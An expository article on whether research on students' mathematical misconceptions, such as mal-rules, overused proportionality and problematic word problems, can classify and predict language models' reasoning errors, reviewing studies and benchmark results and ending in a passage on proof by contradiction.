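# Classifying language model reasoning errors with research on student misconceptions in mathematics

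## What misconception research is and how it could apply to language models

Misconception research is the part of mathematics and science education that studies systematic mistakes, which recur across problems, appear in many students, and often survive the lessons meant to remove them. Researchers have catalogued hundreds of these mistakes, from faulty borrowing in subtraction to faulty rules for rearranging equations. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also get mathematics wrong, and their written working can closely resemble a student's. If the catalogues also fitted models, anyone checking a model's reasoning would know in advance which errors to look for and where. That depends on whether models go wrong where students do and whether errors that look alike have the same cause, and similar written working is not enough to establish either.

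### Slips, misconceptions and mal-rules

Some wrong answers reveal nothing about what a student believes. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) calls these slips and gives the example of a student who writes 7 − 3 = 5. Experts make slips too, and psychologists commonly attribute them to noise in human information processing. Systematic errors, by contrast, occur when a student consistently applies a faulty method because they have learned something wrong or failed to learn something.

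The wrong idea behind a systematic error is usually called a misconception. Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994), in *Misconceptions Reconceived*, define it as a student conception "that produces a systematic pattern of errors". They also require that a researcher be able to infer what the idea is. People often skip this second requirement, and it causes the most trouble when the definition is applied to language models.

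*MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) opens with a student who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The student has added the numerators and added the denominators, carrying a habit from whole numbers over to fractions. Written as a rule that replaces a/b + c/d with (a + c)/(b + d), the mistake is a mal-rule, meaning a wrong procedure exact enough to yield a definite wrong answer on a problem the student has not seen yet. For 1/4 + 2/3 it gives 3/7 instead of 11/12, and for 1/2 + 1/2 it gives 2/4 instead of 1. A student who always follows this rule will get every sum of two positive fractions wrong, because the correct sum is always larger than both fractions and the rule's result never is.

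Most mal-rules produce wrong answers on only some problems. For example, many children subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever row it is in. They correctly get 35 for 58 − 23, but they get 36 instead of 24 for 52 − 28. A mal-rule therefore predicts both which problems a student will miss and the digits of the wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, made such predictions the standard of proof for a "bug", their word for a precisely defined faulty variant of a procedure. They accepted a bug as real only if it could generate the answers to an entire test, because a match that complete is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

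A mal-rule is different from a misconception. *A Framework for Cognitive Diagnosis*, a report on how to diagnose what individual students know, separates the two by treating errors from misconceptions as violations of a subject's principles. In the fraction case, one such principle is that adding a positive amount makes a number bigger. The answer 2/5 violates it because 2/5 is smaller than the 1/2 the student started with. One child might make this error because they see a fraction as two unrelated whole numbers. Another might know the principle but forget the method under pressure and fall back on the only addition they remember. The mal-rule predicts the same answers for both children, so those answers don't show which child has the misconception.

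### Where bugs come from

*Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) began the modern tradition. Brown and Burton wanted a computer system that would explain why a student makes a mistake "as opposed to simply identifying the mistake". They wrote the correct skill as a formal procedure, then looked for small changes to it, such as a deleted rule, that would reproduce a student's answers digit for digit. Burton later automated the search. By VanLehn's count, researchers using the program on thousands of students' tests had found 76 different bugs in subtraction, and similar studies had found 68 in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

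Brown and VanLehn proposed that students have these bugs and not others because they reach an impasse and improvise. A child who has missed part of a procedure follows the steps they know until one looks impossible, such as taking one from a zero. Where a computer program would halt, the child makes a "repair", a local fix that lets the work go on but produces the wrong answer. Brown and VanLehn required their theory to generate the bugs teachers actually see without generating "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no student would ever follow them.

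VanLehn's best example is a bug called Always-Borrow-Left. The textbooks in the study introduced borrowing with two-column problems only. In a two-column problem the column next to the units is also the leftmost column, so a child can't tell from the examples which of those two facts matters. VanLehn supposes that the child remembers both. Then comes 365 − 109, where the column next to the units and the leftmost column are different, and the child is stuck. There are three common repairs:

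- Borrow from the leftmost column, which gives 166. This is the bug.
- Borrow from the neighbouring column, which gives 256, the right answer.
- Skip the decrement altogether, which gives 266, a different bug.

If the gap in the procedure is stable but the choice of repair is not, one child should switch among these answers within a single test. Brown and VanLehn predicted this switching before anyone had evidence of it, and VanLehn later found it, including one test paper on which a pupil used all three repairs. Systematic errors can therefore vary within a test. In one of VanLehn's samples, 49% of third graders, 27% of fourth graders and 13% of fifth graders had stable subtraction bugs. The share of children with no bugs rose from 19% to 60% over the same grades. In each grade, roughly three children in ten were in neither group.

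Derek Sleeman, who coined the term "mal-rule", studied how pupils aged 14 and 15 did algebra. In *Mis-generalization* (1984), Sleeman argued that many of their errors were correct rules with one step left out or replaced. A pupil who turns 4x = 6 into x = 6 has forgotten to divide. One who reduces 6/4 to 3/4 has divided the top by the common factor but not the bottom. Other errors were more fundamental. One pupil went straight from 6x = 3x + 12 to 2x = 9. This follows if the pupil reads 6x as 6 + x and 3x as 3 + x, then moves an x across the equals sign without changing its sign. Asked to explain, the pupil said only that it was all done in one step, which Sleeman took as a sign that the pupil had misunderstood algebraic notation itself.

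Sleeman doubted that impasses explained everything. Pupils often learn rules from worked examples, and an example usually fits more than one rule. Someone who sees 3x = 6 become x = 6/3 may conclude that you divide the right-hand number by the left-hand one, or the larger by the smaller. Both rules work here, but on 6x = 3 the second gives 2 instead of 1/2. On this account, a pupil who switches between answers is choosing among several learned rules rather than getting stuck. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from test papers alone, and Sleeman accepted that each might apply in different situations.

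Sleeman's explanation has a clearer counterpart in language models than VanLehn's, because a language model also learns from examples that underdetermine the rule. VanLehn's explanation depends on the order of lessons and on testing a child halfway through them, while a model trained on a vast mixture of text has no obvious halfway point. This is only an analogy, and a catalogue of errors may not transfer from one group of learners to another. In Sleeman's own work, a computer system loaded with mal-rules that had accounted for most of the difficulties of 15-year-olds failed to diagnose a high percentage of the errors of 24 pupils who were a year younger.

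### Useful knowledge in the wrong place

By the early 1990s, misconceptions had become a standard way to talk about learning. Smith and colleagues accepted the findings but rejected the view that a misconception is a flawed idea that blocks learning and must be replaced with the right one. Learners build new knowledge from what they already know, and it is hard to see how they could do so if their existing ideas were simply wrong.

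Smith and colleagues argue instead that robust misconceptions "have their roots in productive and effective knowledge", which the student has extended to a context where it fails. For example, some students compare the digits after the decimal point as if they were whole numbers. This gives the right answer for 3.4 and 3.671, since 671 is more than 4, but it wrongly makes 0.29 larger than 0.3. The habit comes from years of correct work with whole numbers. Experts do something similar. Smith and colleagues describe a physics expert who balanced forces inside an accelerating frame of reference, which a college examiner would mark wrong. The expert could use this shortcut successfully because they understood its drawbacks.

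The choice of problems determines how much misconception a test will show, because a test made only of traps hides the places where the same idea works. Despite this objection, mal-rules can still be useful predictors within a given range of problems, but a rule that reproduces a student's answers may not be the one the student has in mind. The rival view, in which context decides everything, can fit any set of answers unless its proponents specify beforehand which contexts will trigger which ideas. *What students' learning of representations tells us about constructivism* argues that the two views predict different behaviour from students once they are worked out in detail. The same should hold for models, provided that researchers vary the context as well as the numbers.

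### How a language model answers, and what counts as its error

A language model takes the text so far, divided into tokens (words or parts of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. Developers don't program in a routine for adding fractions; they set the weights by training the model first to predict large amounts of existing text and then to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. A reasoning model has had further training to write a long chain of working before it answers. Each line of working becomes part of the text that the next token depends on, so the model can split up a problem, check a result and start again. Working helps even without that extra training. *Novice Learner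 and Expert Tutor* (Liu, Sonkar and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, a leading model of that year, on 213 school mathematics questions. GPT-4 got 77.4% right when it answered directly and 94.8% when the prompt asked for an explanation first.

Because a model's answers vary randomly, some of its errors roughly resemble a student's slips. A researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times, each time with no memory of the last, which is impossible with a child. An error that appears in three of the hundred runs looks like a slip. An error that appears in all hundred might still depend on a single phrase in the question, so it counts as a misconception only if it recurs when the numbers and the wording change.

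When asked for the value of the 3 in 0.2537, GPT-4 wrote that the 3 was in the hundredths place and chose 3/100 instead of the correct answer, 3/1000. The option it chose was a distractor, a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, often included to attract students with a known misconception. GPT-4 therefore made a mistake that students make, but this one answer doesn't show whether it misunderstood place value or merely miscounted one digit. Finding out would require asking it about many more decimals.

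That error was spontaneous, because the model was trying to answer correctly. Much of the literature on language models and misconceptions is about errors that a model was asked or trained to make. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as a student with a stated misconception. It picked the matching wrong option 61.7% of the time, far below its score for solving the problems correctly. Chen and colleagues used a library of mal-rules written as runnable programs. They showed nine models one worked mistake and asked what the same student would answer on a differently worded problem. Accuracy was 40%, compared with 66% when the models solved problems themselves. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to have particular algebra misconceptions.

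These experiments make sense for tutoring software, which has to anticipate what a pupil will do. They measure what a model knows or can learn about students' errors. A model could imitate the "add tops, add bottoms" error perfectly without ever making it when solving problems normally, or it could make the error occasionally but imitate it badly when told to. Imitation scores are therefore not evidence about whether a model makes such errors spontaneously.

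### Prediction and explanation

The catalogues could help predict models' errors and explain them, and each use needs its own test. By Brown and VanLehn's standard, the catalogues predict models' errors if models fail the problems that students fail and give the same wrong answers. To test an explanation, researchers can change the problem. If a model's error has the same source as a student's, changes that help or hurt the student should have the same effect on the model. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger stops making mistakes when no column needs borrowing. If a model still makes mistakes on those problems, its errors have some other cause. Even a matching response doesn't establish a shared cause, just as the same answer of 2/5 didn't for the two children. Sleeman could interview the pupils about their errors. A model will also explain itself on request,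 but the explanation is more generated text and may not describe the computation behind the original answer.

Prediction has a trap in it as well. Two solvers who are both right most of the time will agree most of the time, even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

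It is 1 when two solvers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose a person gets 60% of a set of items right and a model gets 80%, and on 62% of the items they are right together or wrong together. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the items and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Chance agreement is therefore 0.56, and kappa is (0.62 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.14. Out of 100 items, the results must look like this:

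| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Person wrong | 29 | 11 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model made 20 errors on the 100 items, and 11 of them were on items the person also missed. Chance alone would produce 8 shared errors, so the 62% agreement reflects only three more than chance.

Kappa's maximum is lower when one solver is much better than the other. With these two scores it is about 0.55, because the person misses 40 items and the model misses only 20. A positive kappa is also weak evidence of a shared misconception, since long or badly worded problems can cause both solvers to make errors for different reasons. When kappa is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong, as it is here, it also ignores which wrong answer each solver gave.

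Matching wrong answers also need a chance baseline, which is higher when some wrong answers are more common than others. Suppose a question has three distractors, and 60% of wrong answers go to the first, 30% to the second and 10% to the third, for people and models alike. If two solvers both miss the question and choose their wrong answers independently, they will pick the same one 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), compared with one in three if wrong answers were spread evenly.

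## Classroom test problems given to language models

Giving language models the problems that exposed students' mistakes is the simplest way to test whether a catalogue of those mistakes applies to models. Two types of classroom problems suit this test because education researchers have collected students' results on both for decades. In one, students assume that quantities grow in proportion when they don't. In the other, they do the obvious calculation without noticing that it makes no sense in the situation described.

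### Overused proportionality in students

In the best-known example, a farmer needs about 8 hours to fertilise a square field with a side of 200 m, and students must work out how long a square field with a side of 600 m would take. Most answer 24 hours, because the side is three times as long. But the work depends on the area, which is nine times as large (360,000 square metres instead of 40,000), so the farmer needs about 72 hours. Multiplying every length by k multiplies the area of any figure by k² and the volume of any solid by k³.

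Students who answer 24 assume that multiplying one quantity by k also multiplies the other by k, although the relation isn't proportional. Researchers call this error overused proportionality or the illusion of linearity. It is specific enough to count as a mal-rule because it predicts which wrong answer students will give.

De Bock, Verschaffel and Janssens (1998), in *The Predominance of the Linear Model in Secondary School Students' Solutions*, measured how common the mistake is. They gave twelve problems about enlarged figures to 120 students aged 12 and 13 at a Flemish secondary school. Six could be solved with proportional reasoning, such as one where the farmer digs a ditch around the field, because the work depends on the perimeter. The other six depended on area. The students got 92% of the proportional problems right and 2% of the area problems. In a random sample of 300 wrong answers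 to the area problems, 95% came from proportional reasoning.

They then tested 222 students aged 15 and 16 at the same school, where the curriculum for that age covers similar figures and quadratic functions. These students still got only 17% of the area problems right, against 93% of the proportional ones. They solved 30% of the area problems about squares, 17% of those about circles and 4% of those about irregular figures, such as a map of Belgium. On the proportional problems, scores instead rose from 90% for squares to 97% for irregular figures. Some students had realised that the area of a square doesn't grow in proportion to its side, and had begun to doubt proportional reasoning where it was correct.

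The mistake starts and worsens in primary school. *Students' Overreliance on Proportionality* (Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues, 2004) tested 729 pupils in grades 2 to 6 on simpler problems. One asks how long 6 towels take to dry on a clothesline if 3 towels take 12 hours. In another, Ellen and Kim run around a track at the same speed, but Ellen started later. When Ellen has run 5 rounds, Kim has run 15, and pupils have to say how many Kim has run when Ellen has run 30. The answer is 40, because Kim stays 10 rounds ahead, but a pupil who reasons proportionally will say 90.

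| | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to proportional problems | 53.9% | 73.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| Proportional answers to all non-proportional problems | 29.3% | 37.5% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| Proportional answers to the towels problem | 59.2% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 70.1% |
| Proportional answers to the runners problem | 4.6% | 17.0% | 35.8% | 50.3% |

Up to grade 5, students make the mistake more often as their proportional reasoning improves. Hardly any third graders reasoned proportionally about the runners, but half of the sixth graders did, after years of practice with proportion. This fits the account of Smith and colleagues, who trace misconceptions to useful knowledge that students extend too far. Adults make the mistake too. Van Dooren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 32 of 33 trainee primary teachers gave the proportional answer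 to a similar running problem. They also found that many older students, some at university, believed four rolls of a die are twice as likely as two to produce a six. The chance is about 31% with two rolls (1 − (5/6)²) and about 52% with four (1 − (5/6)⁴).

The wording of a problem can change the error rate. The field problem gives three numbers and students must find a fourth, which is how textbooks usually present proportion. In a later experiment, the same research group told students that the side was three times as long and asked how many times longer the work would take. Students answered 41% of the non-proportional problems correctly with this wording and 23% with the usual one. The choice of numbers also affects the error rate, but only for younger pupils. Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2007), in *The role of number structures in pupils' over-reliance on proportional methods*,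 tested 508 pupils on problems in which the numbers either did or didn't divide evenly. Fourth graders misused proportion much more often when the numbers divided evenly. The effect was smaller in fifth grade and absent in sixth.

Drawings made little difference in the original experiments, mostly because students ignored them. The researchers told one group of 12- and 13-year-olds to sketch each problem first, but the group did so for fewer than half of the area problems. A practical task worked much better. In *Students' Overreliance on Linearity*, Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2005) selected 72 sixth graders who had made the proportional mistake on a written test. They told each pupil that a square doll's house floor with 12 cm sides takes 4 tiles, and asked how many tiles a square floor with 36 cm sides takes. The correct answer is 36. Of the 24 pupils who read this as an ordinary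 word problem, one got it right. Another 24 also received a drawing, and 16 of them answered correctly. The last 24 had to fetch the right number of tiles for real floors in front of them, and 20 succeeded.

A day or two later, all 72 took another written test that included a version of the field problem. Sixty-two gave the incorrect proportional answer, including 17 of the 20 who had earlier fetched the right number of tiles.

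Longer teaching has a larger effect. In *Remedying secondary school students' illusion of linearity*, Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2004) gave eighth graders ten lessons aimed at the mistake. The students then automatically applied proportion to non-proportional geometry problems far less often, but some still reasoned proportionally about everything, and others started using non-proportional methods on proportional problems.

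To find the causes, the group interviewed 40 students aged 12 to 16 about the paint needed for an enlarged picture of Father Christmas. At first 38 reasoned proportionally, and eight still did after four increasingly strong hints. Van Dooren and colleagues attributed the mistake to several related causes. Proportion seems self-evident to students, so they feel no need to justify it. Many also have gaps in their geometry, and their habits and beliefs about word problems keep them from checking. One student in the interviews agreed that the picture itself needed nine times the paint, but thought this was irrelevant because you are supposed to solve a word problem from the information in its text.

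### What this predicts for models

If models overuse proportionality as students do, most of their wrong answers to the field problem should be 24. They should also make more errors on irregular figures than on squares, and more when the problem gives three numbers than when it states the ratio. They should make fewer errors when the problem is presented as a practical job, with floors and tiles described in words.

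Some of the causes have plausible counterparts in a language model. Like a fifth grader's textbook, its training text presumably contains many three-number problems for which proportion is right. A model might also learn to expect that a word problem needs only the numbers in its text. Gaps in geometry knowledge are a less likely cause in a model that can state the k² rule when asked.

A model could also answer 24 because it uses whatever method usually goes with the wording. Both explanations predict the same answer on the field problem, but they predict different results when a problem is worded like a famous trick question for which proportion is wrong, with the details changed so that proportion is right. A solver who overuses proportionality will get that problem right, whereas one who follows the wording will get it wrong.

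### Reflection problems with altered rules

The Cognitive Reflection Test is a psychological test made up of short problems for which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reproduces the classic problems and adds new versions. In one problem, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the task is to find how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the correct answer is 5 minutes. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the task is to find when it covers half the lake. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the correct answer is 47. Both tempting answers are examples of overused proportionality.

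According to *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), language models began making human-like errors on such problems, but the errors disappeared in GPT-4. GPT-4 may have reasoned better or learned the pattern of these particular problems.

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, tried to separate these possibilities by changing the mathematics of the problems while keeping most of the words. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, and told them to think step by step. They ran each set of problems three times.

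In the altered machines-and-widgets problems, people walk together instead of working together, so the number of people no longer matters. In one of the original problems, 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and the model must work out how long 4 people take to tailor 4. The answer is 7 hours. In an altered version, 7 people walking together might take 7 hours to cover 7 km, in which case 4 people would take 4 hours to cover 4 km. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.0% on the original problems to 33.3% on the altered ones, and Gemini 1.5's fell from 94.7% to 19.3%. In 52.8% of the errors across the five models, the model kept the old method and used the number of people in the calculation.

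The proportional answer is correct in the walking example, so this error differs from the one in the towels problem, although pupils there also used a number that made no difference. A pupil who believes that k times as much always takes k times as long would correctly answer 4 hours. A model that answers 7 hours has used the method for the trick question, where proportion fails. This kind of error is evidence that the model is following the wording rather than overusing proportionality.

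The lily-pad set shows the same thing more clearly. Ma and colleagues replaced doubling with a constant daily increase, so that reaching half the total takes about half the time. A model that overused proportionality would again get the right answer, yet average accuracy dropped from 86.8% to 12.5%. Depending on the model, between 71.5% and 85.7% of responses treated the growth as exponential, which is the reverse of students' tendency to treat nonlinear relationships as linear.

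A third set of problems was originally about two prices that add up to a known total. In the altered versions, the routes to two places share a stretch of road, so their lengths don't simply add up. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 1.5%, and 95.9% of the errors came from adding the distances anyway.

Ma and colleagues repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and it averaged 10.0% on the altered problems. It had no such trouble when they changed only the numbers in the lily-pad problems, for example by having an infection triple every three days instead of doubling every day. The five older models' average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 53.1% when all three numbers were changed. Part of that drop may be because the problems were harder, since finding when a city was 1/27 infected takes more steps than finding when it was half infected. But o1-preview could evidently carry out the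 method with new numbers, so it hadn't just memorised the answers, though it didn't detect when the method no longer applied.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models' problem-solving resembles human intuition more than human reasoning, but their own comparison with people makes this hard to accept. People did better on the walking and constant-growth problems than on the originals because the changes had made them easier. If the same change helps people and hurts models, the two groups' errors probably have different causes. The human evidence is limited, though, because it comes from five researchers in the same laboratory, who each answered a fifth of the problems.

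Students sometimes behave like these models. After the ten lessons on non-proportional problems, some of the eighth graders used their new methods where plain proportion was correct. Perhaps students and models both use the method they associate with a type of problem. This description fits the evidence, but it predicts much less than overused proportionality does, because anticipating a model's wrong answer requires first knowing which famous problem the wording resembles.

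Longer working doesn't necessarily fix this. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested reasoning models on simple counting questions worded to resemble well-known paradoxes. In their written working, the models identified the familiar framing and then tried to apply the paradox's complex solution to a trivial question.

Ma and colleagues' problems don't involve area, volume or probability, where the evidence from students is strongest. A direct test would use the field problem with new numbers, alongside ditch problems that proportional reasoning solves correctly. It would vary the shape and wording, as the Flemish researchers did, and measure how often the wrong answer is the proportional one. It would also need current models, since o1-preview dates from 2024 and its 10% result is a poor guide to a model released two years later.

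### Problematic word problems

A problematic word problem is one whose obvious arithmetic gives an answer that is wrong or meaningless in the situation described. For example, Steve buys four planks, each 2.5 m long, and wants to saw them into 1 m pieces. How many pieces will he have? The answer is 8, because each plank yields only two 1 m pieces, with half a metre left over, but the obvious calculation is 4 × 2.5 = 10. The most famous example is absurd: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, so how old is the captain? In the original study, published in France in 1980, 78% of first and second graders worked out an age from the two numbers, such as 26 + 10 = 36.

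Some of these problems overlap with the research on proportionality. In one, Sven's record for the 50 m breaststroke is 54 seconds, and the solver must work out how long he takes to swim 200 m. Multiplying by four gives 216 seconds, but swimmers can't keep up their record 50 m pace for 200 m. Van Dooren and colleagues report that more than 90% of pupils at the end of primary school gave the proportional answer to a similar problem about running.

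In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) first reviewed 213 studies to see which word problems researchers give to language models. Of these studies, 146 used GSM8K, a set of school problems that take a few steps of basic arithmetic. Only three used classic problems from mathematics education, which are designed to probe how people think. In the standard sets, the situation described usually matters little to the solution. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a finding that AI systems could still correctly answer 60% to 80% of the problems in two older sets after researchers had removed the question.

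The researchers then ran their own test on 287 problems. They drew 100 at random from each of two widely used sets, GSM8K and SVAMP. Another 48 came from mathematics education, including 20 from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and 20 new ones with the same mathematics in a different context. The remaining 39 were classic problematic word problems. Five OpenAI models answered every problem five times, which produced 7,175 answers. The only instruction was "You're solving a mathematical word problem". The researchers set GPT-5's reasoning effort, which controls how much working the model does before it answers, to high.

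Most studies of this kind have software compare the final number with an answer key. Strohmaier instead read and coded every answer by hand, and a second person independently coded 8% of them, with a kappa of 0.84. The codes were:

- **Wrong:** the model chose a wrong operation, misused the numbers or miscalculated.
- **Solved:** it did the obvious calculation and took the situation at face value.
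- **Noticed:** it remarked that something was odd, then did the obvious calculation anyway.
- **Addressed:** it adapted the problem or made a realistic assumption.
- **Declined:** it said that the problem has no meaningful answer.

For the planks problem, only answers classed as "addressed" were acceptable. For nonsensical problems like the captain's age, answers classed as "declined" were acceptable too. Noticing the oddity but calculating anyway was not acceptable in either case. The shares of acceptable answers were as follows.

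| Problem set | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic problematic problems | 51.3% | 56.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics education | 79.2% | 84.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| GSM8K | 82.6% | 95.0% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| SVAMP | 78.6% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 92.4% |

The newer models made almost no errors on ordinary problems. The reasoning model o3 solved all 213 in all five runs. It scored 100% on the PISA problems, on which 15-year-olds had averaged 41%.

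Scores on SVAMP, an apparent exception, stopped at about 92%, probably because some of its problems are flawed. Strohmaier and colleagues found that nine of the 100 problems in their random sample were nonsensical, with missing information or an impossible situation. A model that solved the other 91 and took these nine at face value would score 91%.

On problems like the planks, which require everyday knowledge, the share of answers that used it rose from 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85% for o3. Nonsensical problems remained harder. All five models declined about a third of them, mostly ones like the captain's age, where the question plainly has nothing to do with the numbers. They were less reliable when the flaw was subtle. Even o3 treated 29% of the nonsensical problems as if they made sense. In one, it multiplied a worker's weekly savings of $275 by a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, which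 is more than 22 years.

In one problem, a man wants to stretch a rope between two poles 12 m apart by tying together pieces 1.5 m long. Dividing 12 by 1.5 gives 8, but the knots use up rope, so he needs more than 8 pieces. Only one of the 25 answers was right, and it came from GPT-5.

### Whether models make sense of word problems

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models have mastered a superficial way of solving word problems without making sense of them. They argue that a model translates the tokens of a problem directly into a solution, whereas a student should first picture the situation and then turn it into mathematics. They also point to training, where the common problem sets reward a definite number and almost never reward questioning the problem.

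The argument from tokens can't explain the results, because GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5 both write their answers token by token, yet acceptable answers on the classic set rose from 51.3% to 80.0%. Strohmaier and colleagues suggest that models take the context into account only when they can't solve the problem otherwise, but the planks problem and another classic both have an easy calculation available. In the other classic, a shop sells 312 Christmas cards in December, and the task is to work out how many it will sell in January, February and March together. Multiplying by three gives 936, but in an answer that Strohmaier and colleagues quote, o3 put the total at about 0, because people stop buying Christmas cards after Christmas. It is hard to say what more making sense of the problem would require.

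However, GPT-5 may have reached 80% partly by recognising the problems, given how badly o1-preview did on altered versions of famous ones. The classic problems come from papers published between 1980 and 1997, and many are well known. Strohmaier and colleagues used them as published, although they wrote new versions of the PISA problems because the models had probably seen the originals in training. Replacing the planks with pipes and the captain with a bus driver would not be enough to rule out recognition. The test would also need versions in which the obvious calculation is right. For example, if Steve has four containers of 2.5 litres and wants to fill 1-litre bottles, the answer is 10, but a model that had only learned to reject the obvious calculation in such questions would say 8.

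The argument from training is stronger, and it has a close parallel in schools. Children who calculate the captain's age may know that their answer is absurd. Strohmaier and colleagues explain that these children think a mathematics problem doesn't have to make sense and that their teacher expects a number. Van Dooren and colleagues note that pupils sometimes realise proportion doesn't fit a problem but answer proportionally anyway, because they feel every word problem needs a numerical answer. A child's absurd answer is therefore weak evidence that the child misunderstood the situation.

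The same caution should apply to models. In one answer, GPT-4.1 calculated that Jill had −3 peaches, described this as unusual and proposed to "continue as per the math". In up to 16% of answers to nonsensical problems, the model identified the flaw and calculated anyway. The instruction probably encouraged this because it announced a mathematical word problem, and people who pose one normally want a number.

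Strohmaier and colleagues think it very likely that prompting or training models to consider the real situation would improve their results. If so, their conclusion is too strong. If adding a one-sentence warning that some problems have no sensible answer got rid of most face-value answers, the models could already take the situation into account, and their errors came from wrong guesses about what the user wanted. Errors that persisted despite the warning would be better evidence of a failure to understand. The rope problem is a good candidate, since nearly all the answers missed the knots and the question contained nothing absurd to ignore. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers, because a better instruction can fix only the errors caused by wrong guesses about what the user wanted.

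No students took these 287 problems, so the results show that models make the same kinds of mistakes as students, but not that they make them on the same problems. Researchers have mostly made that item-by-item comparison with multiple-choice questions. GPT-5, the newest model tested, came out in August 2025 and scored barely higher than o3 on the classic set. A small difference between two models is weak evidence of a trend, and later models may score much higher than both.

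### Understanding, planning and calculating

A solver can make a mistake on a word problem when reading the text, choosing the operations or doing the arithmetic. In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, Opedal and colleagues (2024) tested these steps separately. For each step, they chose a bias that education researchers had found in children and generated new word problems to see whether models had it too.

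"Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?" tests models for children's biases in three steps of solving word problems: understanding the text, planning a solution and calculating the answer. The test of understanding uses comparisons whose wording suggests the wrong operation. If Anna has 12 apples, which is 5 more than Ben has, you subtract to find Ben's number, although the text says "more". Children find this harder than a problem whose wording matches the operation. The test of planning uses problems in which apples change hands and problems that compare two fixed amounts. Children do better on the first kind, even when the arithmetic is identical. The test of calculating uses sums with and without carrying, since carrying makes addition harder for children. The models showed child-like biases in understanding and planning but not in calculating.

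The most precise catalogues of student errors may therefore be a poor fit for language models. These catalogues, such as the 76 subtraction bugs that VanLehn counted, describe errors in calculation, the step where Opedal and colleagues found no likeness to children. Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that few model errors come from arithmetic. When they changed the numbers in the lily-pad problems, wrong solution steps accounted for at least 93% of the five older models' errors in every version, and arithmetic alone for less than 7%. Five researchers attempted the same problems, and 82.1% of their errors were in the arithmetic, which they blamed on fatigue after so many calculations.

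## Errors in written proofs, including proof by contradiction

When a word problem has a numerical answer, a researcher can compare a model's answer with the one a mal-rule predicts. A proof problem gives the conclusion in advance, so any mistake is in the argument. Education researchers have therefore sorted students' mistakes by the kind of step that fails, and people who grade models' proofs have made similar lists. The lists share some mistakes, such as treating a few examples as proof of a general claim. The lists work poorly for proof by contradiction, because a wrong step can produce a contradiction that looks just like the end of a correct proof.

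### How proof by contradiction works

To prove a statement by contradiction, you assume it is false and reason from that assumption until you reach something impossible. If every step was correct, only the assumption can be wrong, so the statement is true.

Rabin and Quarfoot (2021), in *Sources of Students’ Difficulties with Proof By Contradiction*, studied how students in a university course used the method. One exam problem asked them to prove that √(2/5) is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. A correct proof has five steps:

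1. Assume that √(2/5) = a/b, where a/b is a fraction in lowest terms.
2. Square both sides and rearrange to get 5a² = 2b².
3. The right-hand side is even, so 5a² is even, and therefore a is even. Write a = 2k.
4. Then 20k² = 2b², so b² = 10k², and b is even too.
5. If a and b are both even, a/b is not in lowest terms. This contradicts step 1.

The opening assumption takes more care when the statement has the form "if A then B". Such a statement is false only when A holds and B doesn't, so the prover assumes both A and not-B. For example, to prove that n is even if n² is even, the prover assumes that n² is even and n is odd. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd. That contradicts the assumption that n² is even.

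Most theorems are about every number of some kind, and a single exception makes them false. The correct assumption in a proof by contradiction is therefore that at least one exception exists. The prover can't choose the exception and can use only the properties it has by assumption.

### Ways to misuse the method

A student can start a proof by contradiction with an incorrect negation of the statement. Rabin and Quarfoot asked students to prove that multiplying an irrational number by any rational number except zero gives an irrational result. Some began by assuming that "the product of an irrational number and a nonzero rational number is rational". Mathematicians would normally read this as a statement about all such products, but the correct negation is that at least one such product is rational. The mistake usually didn't affect the rest of the proof, because the students went on to reason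 as if they had written the correct negation.

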